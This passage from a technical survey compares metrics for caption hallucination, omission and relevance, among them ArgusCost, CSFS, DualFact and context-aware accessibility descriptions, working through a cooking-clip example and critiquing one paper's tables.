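where $n$ is the number of sentences checked and $d$ is the number of supported action sentences. They call the result ArgusCost-H for hallucinations and ArgusCost-O for omissions. Lower is better for both.

Neither the hallucination cost nor the omission cost is a percentage of sentences, because the first term of the denominator excludes supported actions. Suppose the human caption of the cooking clip reads, "The cook pours milk into a bowl of eggs. The cook stirs with a whisk." Caption D supports the sentence about stirring but not the one about pouring, so the total cost is 1. With $n = 2$ and $d = 1$, the denominator is also 1, so D's omission cost is 100, the worst possible, even though D covers one of the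 two sentences. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, at 41, but probably fewer than 41% of its sentences lacked support.

Most of the 23 models omitted more than they invented. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an omission cost of about 60. A version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video trained on preference data had a hallucination cost of 45, close to the best models, but an omission cost of 85. Rawal and colleagues think it leaves out details in which it has low confidence, which a precision score rewards. Across all the models, though, those that invented less also tended to omit less, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two costs.

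The margin by which omissions outweigh inventions depends partly on the length of the human captions. These were about twice as long as the models' captions (477 tokens against 234, in the paper's cost estimate), so a model could hardly have covered everything in them. Shorter human captions would have made the same models look more complete but also less truthful, because a true detail missing from the human caption counts as a hallucination. Rawal and colleagues give the example of a flower in the background. About two-thirds of the hallucinations they counted were undetermined, not contradicted, and some of those were probably true.

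A check with 26 graduate students supports this reading. They watched videos and agreed with 91.3% of GPT-4o's verdicts on the models' sentences. The most common disagreement was over visual details that GPT-4o had marked as hallucinations but the students could see in the video.

Some omissions occur because the event isn't in the frames the model was given. Rawal and colleagues gave five models between 2 and 64 frames per video. With more frames, all five omitted less, but only three hallucinated steadily less.

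Judging a video costs about 1.2 cents, so human captions account for nearly all the expense. Rawal and colleagues saved work by taking 460 of the 500 videos from a dataset in which GPT-4o had drafted the captions and people had corrected them. If GPT-4o left something out and nobody added it, no model loses points for omitting it.

### A weighted list of required facts

Shi and colleagues write the outside list down explicitly. For 498 videos, annotators drew up two sets of facts. Core facts are the entities, events and changes that a caption needs in order to preserve the main content, and each has a weight $w_e$ for its importance. Support facts are additional attributes and context. Software suggested candidates, but annotators checked every suggestion against the video, added what was missing and settled disputes about which set a fact belonged to. This is slow work, though the lists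 then serve for any number of captions. (DualFact's annotated facts allow a similar count of omissions.)

Let $m(e, C)$ be 1 if a reader can recover fact $e$ from caption $C$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$R_{\text{core}} = \frac{\sum_{e \in \text{core}} w_e\, m(e, C)}{\sum_{e \in \text{core}} w_e}, \qquad R_{\text{sup}} = \frac{\sum_{e \in \text{support}} m(e, C)}{\text{number of support facts}}.$$

With $P$ for factual precision, the overall score, called CSFS, is

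$$\text{CSFS} = 0.8 \times \frac{2\,P\,R_{\text{core}}}{P + R_{\text{core}}} + 0.2 \times R_{\text{sup}}.$$

The large term is the harmonic mean of precision and core recall, so a caption needs both. Support facts can contribute at most 0.2.

For the cooking clip, suppose the core facts are that the cook pours milk into the eggs (weight 3) and that the cook stirs (weight 2). The support facts are that there is a bowl and that the tool is a whisk. Four of the captions then score as follows:

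| Caption | Precision | Core recall | Support recall | CSFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B (invented fork) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| C (milk and eggs swapped) | 0.86 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| D (stirring only) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Caption D falls from a tie for first place to last. Caption C loses points twice because the swapped pouring is a false statement and also fails to match the core fact about the milk.

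Shi and colleagues deleted either core or support facts from captions of 300 short videos, and the score fell as intended. Its average dropped from 0.929 to 0.884 without the core facts and to 0.904 without the support facts, and in each case the score fell for 93% of the captions. FactVC's average didn't change when core facts were deleted, because the version they tested processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption.

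The test was fairly easy. The original captions contained 99% of the core facts by weight, so each deletion left a gap in a nearly complete text. Ordinary captions are much less complete. Those that Qwen3.8-27B wrote in a single pass scored only 66.5 out of 100 on the full benchmark. Shi and colleagues also note that the test doesn't show whether people would agree with the scores, or whether the scores would hold if the captions were split differently.

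Caption D shows how much the list can affect a score. If the pouring and the stirring had equal weight, D would score 0.63 instead of 0.56. If the annotators had written both actions as one core fact, "The cook pours milk into the eggs and stirs," D wouldn't match it and would score 0.10.

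## True statements that do not matter to the task

Caption E, "A lemon lies on a counter near a cook," splits into five statements: there is a lemon, there is a counter, there is a cook, the lemon lies on the counter, and the lemon is near the cook. All five are true, so E scores 5/5, but someone who wants to repeat the cooking step learns nothing from it. E isn't an error under FactVC's definition either. Liu and Wan count text as wrong if it contradicts the video or describes something that doesn't appear in it, and the lemon does appear.

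### Padding a false caption with true detail

Irrelevant detail can also hide a mistake. Caption B mentions a fork that isn't in the image and scores 5/7, or 0.71. The sentence "A yellow lemon lies on a wooden counter" would add five true statements (there is a lemon, it is yellow, there is a counter, it is wooden, and the lemon lies on it). The score would rise to 10/12, or 0.83, even though the caption would still say the cook stirs with the fork. Adding 13 true statements instead of five would raise the score to 0.90, and adding 33 would raise it to 0.95.

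Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of padding on biographies. They gave each correct claim a 50% chance of being replaced with a false one, then appended sentences from models trained to write trivial or repetitive facts. With enough filler, the damaged biographies got higher FActScores than the undamaged ones, but this never happened when the researchers applied their filter, CORE.

CORE's main defense is to give low weight to claims that are easy to guess. This wouldn't lower the weight of the lemon claim, because a lemon on the counter is hard to guess. CORE also has an optional relevance check, which gives a claim zero weight if the sentence it came from is irrelevant. The check would exclude the lemon claim in the padded caption, where the lemon has its own sentence. It probably wouldn't exclude the claim in "A cook pours milk into a bowl of eggs beside a yellow lemon," because that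 sentence as a whole is relevant.

Even with perfect relevance labels, an evaluator has to decide what to do with the irrelevant statements. In this table, the only relevant statement in E is that there is a cook:

| Treatment of irrelevant statements | Caption B | B with the lemon sentence | Caption E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them like any others | 5/7 = 0.71 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Leave them out | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
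| Count them as wrong | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/12 = 0.42 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

Leaving irrelevant statements out of the score stops padding from raising it, but E still gets a perfect score, so a measure of coverage is also needed. Counting irrelevant statements as wrong lowers E's score, but the score then no longer measures truth. A caption with one invented object can score higher than a correct caption that describes a lot of background.

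### How DualFact separates invented from irrelevant

DualFact, the metric for instructional videos, tries to tell the two problems apart. Oguz and colleagues first have a verifier accept or reject each fact in a caption. A second model then looks for the thing the fact names in the video frames. Let $G(f)$ be 1 if that model finds it in at least one frame and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be the set of rejected facts. Then

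$$\text{hallucination}(f) = \mathbb{1}[G(f)=0 \wedge f \in R], \qquad \text{salience}(f) = \mathbb{1}[G(f)=1 \wedge f \in R].$$

Omissions run in the other direction. For an entity $e$, with $F_{\text{ref}}$ the annotators' facts and $F_{\text{cap}}$ the facts in the caption,

$$\text{omission}(e) = \mathbb{1}[e \in F_{\text{ref}} \wedge e \notin F_{\text{cap}}].$$

DualFact counts a fact as a salience error only if it first fails verification, so the result depends on what the verifier checks the fact against. Suppose the extractor turns caption E into "Ingredient is lemon." If the verifier compares this with caption A, it will reject the fact, and the visibility model should then detect the lemon and label the mention a salience error. If the verifier uses the clip instead, it may accept the fact because the clip shows a lemon, and DualFact will then record no error.

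The next table shows the results with the reference caption as the evidence. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of the errors of that type, not of everything the captions mentioned.

| | Hallucination, reference only | Omission, with visibility check | Hallucination, with visibility check | Salience, with visibility check | Share of rejected mentions found in the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
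| YouCook3 ingredients | 34.57 | 65.43 | 16.89 | 17.68 | 51% |
| YouCook3 tools | 50.20 | 53.83 | 37.85 | 8.31 | 18% |
| YouCook3 locations | 59.97 | 44.72 | 54.17 | 1.11 | 2% |
| CraftBench objects | 48.94 | 51.06 | 12.77 | 36.17 | 74% |
| CraftBench tools | 39.98 | 60.02 | 37.04 | 2.94 | 7% |
| CraftBench locations | 83.21 | 16.92 | 58.02 | 25.06 | 30% |

A check against the reference caption alone would have counted all the rejected mentions as hallucinations. But about half of the rejected ingredients and three-quarters of the rejected CraftBench objects were apparently visible, so such a check badly overstates how much a captioner hallucinates.

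Using only the video has the opposite problem. When the verifier judged YouCook3 ingredients against the video, the visibility model found none of the rejected ones there, so salience errors made up 0% of the total. They made up 12% for tools and 5.61% for locations. By contrast, when people watched the video, almost half of the role facts they faulted were visible but inessential. The verifier seems to accept nearly anything visible, perhaps because it was trained mainly to detect things that are absent.

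### How reliable is the visibility check?

The visibility model is the object check that found only 59.95% of visible objects and rejected 82.81% of absent ones. If those rates applied to the lemon in caption E, DualFact would have about a 40% chance of calling it a hallucination.

With known error rates, an evaluator could try to correct the split. If a share $v$ of the rejected mentions is really visible, the model should report

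$$0.5995\,v + 0.1719\,(1-v).$$

For YouCook3 ingredients it reported 51%, which gives $v = 0.79$. On this estimate, hallucinations would fall from 16.89% of ingredient errors to about 7%, and salience errors would rise from 17.68% to about 27%.

The same correction fails elsewhere in the table. Whatever the true value of $v$, the model should report between 17% and 60% of rejected mentions as visible, but three of the six figures fall outside that range. The 74% for CraftBench objects would mean that more than 100% of the rejected mentions were visible. The 2% for YouCook3 locations and 7% for CraftBench tools are below the 17% that the model's false alarms alone should produce.

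The error rates must therefore differ between kinds of object or between datasets. The paper gives a single pair of rates without naming the dataset. The absent objects in its test were substitutes for ingredients and tools, so the test provides little evidence about locations. The visibility model probably labels many visible ingredients as hallucinations, but 7% is too precise to rely on. Labeling a few hundred rejected mentions by hand for each kind of object would give a usable correction.

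The paper's text and tables also disagree in several places:

- The text says tools and locations follow the same trend as ingredients. In YouCook3, salience accounts for only 8.31% of tool errors and 1.11% of location errors.
- According to the text, 100% of action-related errors remain hallucinations when the video is the evidence. The table has no row for actions, and the 100% is in the ingredient row.
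- The abstract says DualFact's agreement with people is especially strong for relational facts, but the correlations are higher for role facts.

The visibility check also changes the share of omissions, though it should only divide the rejected mentions into two groups. Omissions rise from 49.80% to 53.83% of tool errors in YouCook3 and from 40.03% to 44.72% of location errors. If the number of omissions stayed the same, about a sixth of the rejected tools and locations disappeared from the count. The visibility model may have produced no usable answer for them, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

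### What counts as a salience error

DualFact counts both the swap in caption C and the lemon in caption E as salience errors, and even a perfect visibility check would not separate these very different mistakes. In one of Oguz and colleagues' examples, a cook cuts a cucumber near a lemon, and the caption says "cut the lemon." That caption is false as well as irrelevant, and someone who follows it will cut the wrong thing.

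The category can also include useful details. Annotators recorded the smallest set of roles needed to describe each step. If they left out the counter where a cook kneads dough, a caption that mentions it may count as a salience error, even though it describes where the action happens.

Two further checks would separate most of these cases. An evaluator could first look up the rejected item in the reference facts. Those for caption C include both the milk and the eggs, but in other roles, so C has a role error. The lemon is missing from the reference facts for the other two captions. The evaluator could then check the video, and would find that nobody cuts the lemon in the cucumber clip but that the lemon in E does lie on the counter.

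### Who decides what matters?

The recipe largely determines which details of a cooking step matter, but a general caption has no such standard. For someone who can't see the kitchen and wants to know whether there is a lemon on the counter, E is the best of the five captions.

*Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a park with a gazebo in the center and a sculpture in the foreground. A description of the gazebo is useful in an encyclopedia article about gazebos but not in one about sculpture. A metric that receives only the image and the description has to give the same score in both cases. The paper makes this argument about metrics such as CLIPScore, but it applies equally to FaithScore and FIFA.

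To test how much context matters, Kreiss and colleagues paired each of 18 images with three Wikipedia articles and had people write descriptions for them. Sixteen blind or low-vision participants then rated 68 of the descriptions. How relevant the details were to the article (a coefficient of 0.44) and how well the participant could imagine the picture (0.42) predicted the overall rating about equally well. CLIPScore barely correlated with the overall ratings (0.075), and a version that also compared the description with the article correlated only weakly (0.201). *ContextRef* (2023) turned the idea into a benchmark, in which people rate descriptions in context and metrics score them.

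Blind users of description apps usually photograph something without an article around it. Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People Visual Questions*, used earlier users' questions in place of an article. For each new photograph, their system found the four most similar ones in a database of 491 and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the questions people had asked about them. The descriptions written with these questions answered the user's actual question, which the model never saw, for 70 of 92 photographs, compared with 58 without them. Evaluators preferred these descriptions in 54.3% of comparisons and the ordinary ones in 20.7%. The evaluators were researchers who could see the user's question, so blind users might choose differently. Still, past questions look like a promising source for a list of what matters.

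For someone walking down a street, a true description can be useless if it doesn't help them avoid an obstacle. In the first pilot of *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025), six blind or low-vision participants wanted directions and distances in meters or steps, not general warnings to watch out for cars. Preferences can also depend on the place. Participants in *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) wanted broader instructions outdoors than in a confined space such as a kitchen.

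### Scores that take importance into account

Several recent methods try to give important content more weight, most simply by telling a model to use its judgment. *VCap* (2026) instructs its judge to give more weight to main subjects, actions and key attributes than to minor background details. A prompt in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) has the judge assess how well a caption selects important content and penalize excess information. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) tells its judge to imagine describing the image to a visually impaired person and to ignore the caption's length. Caption B with the lemon sentence could lose points under the second prompt and gain them under the third. None of these instructions specifies what the reader wants to use the caption for, so the judge has to guess.

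Weighting statements by type doesn't solve the problem either. The checklists in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* give visual details a weight of 2 and interactions a weight of 1.5. If the human caption mentioned that the lemon was yellow, that detail would count for more than the pouring of the milk.

Lists made for a particular purpose are more informative. Gupta, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *BodyCam-VQA*, studied captions for one-minute clips from police body cameras. Their reference for each clip has separate lists of important events, visual details and auxiliary details. A statement counts as accurate if it matches anything on any list, but only important events count toward completeness. Three of their systems had the same accuracy:

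| System | Accuracy | Important events covered | Visual details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, single pass | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single pass | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with follow-up questions from a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Accuracy alone would rank all three systems equally, although the first covered well under half as many important events as the third. The first also covered slightly more visual detail than the second, so it didn't simply describe less of everything. People judged accuracy, and two language models judged coverage. The two models' scores for the first system differed by 5 points on events and 11 on visual details, which is too little to explain the gap in events.

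*EgoCaptioner* (2026), a captioning model for first-person video, divides the facts in its overview sentences into core and detail. It checks the reference facts against the model's caption and the caption's facts against the reference, then combines the results into one F1 score. Mentioning a lemon that is in the video would lower that score if the reference didn't include it, whether or not the reader wanted to know about the lemon.

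The CSFS score by Shi and colleagues combines precision with weighted coverage of required facts. Caption E scores 0 because it covers none of the core and support facts used earlier for the cooking clip. But adding the lemon sentence still raises caption B's score from 0.77 to 0.83, because the precision part counts every true statement equally. The coverage part prevents a caption from scoring well on irrelevant detail alone, but padding can still raise the score of a caption that covers some required facts. To prevent that, the precision part would also need to treat irrelevant statements differently.

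### When extra detail is useful

A good argument against penalizing background detail at all is that a caption may have many readers, and its author can't know what each will ask. Shi and colleagues also test captions with questions the captioner never saw. If one of those questions is about the lemon, the caption should have mentioned it.

Their CSFS score reflects this. When they added about 20% more correct detail to captions, the average score rose from 0.929 to 0.969. Nearly all of the increase came from better coverage of support facts, which rose from 66.8% to 87.3%. Annotators had already listed these details, so the test doesn't show that arbitrary background should earn credit.

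Some blind readers may also want more detail than the usual advice to keep descriptions short allows. In Kreiss and colleagues' study, blind and low-vision participants tended to rate longer descriptions higher, while sighted participants did not. People wrote those descriptions, which averaged about 25 words, so the result may not extend to a 200-word caption from a model. Kim and colleagues' participants had mixed preferences between more detail and brevity.

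The case for detail is strongest when captions are used as training data. A model learning to recognize lemons benefits from a caption that mentions one, even if the recipe doesn't use it. Penalizing details that are irrelevant to the recipe would remove this useful information.

Asking for more text doesn't reliably produce more useful detail. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* tested six captioning models on 198 images and divided each caption into quarters. Sentences that neither matched nor contradicted anything in a human description made up 10% of the first quarter and 28% of the last. Some may be correct details that the human writer left out, but others are filler, such as a remark that the atmosphere is calm and pleasant. In three of the six models, contradictions were less common in the last quarter than in the first, so a score that counts only errors could make these endings look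 better than the openings.

The training method in the same paper therefore rewards details that match the human description and penalizes vague sentences at the end. It also sets a length limit for each image, because a model could otherwise get a higher reward for coverage by writing more. The limit rises with the number of claims in the human description.
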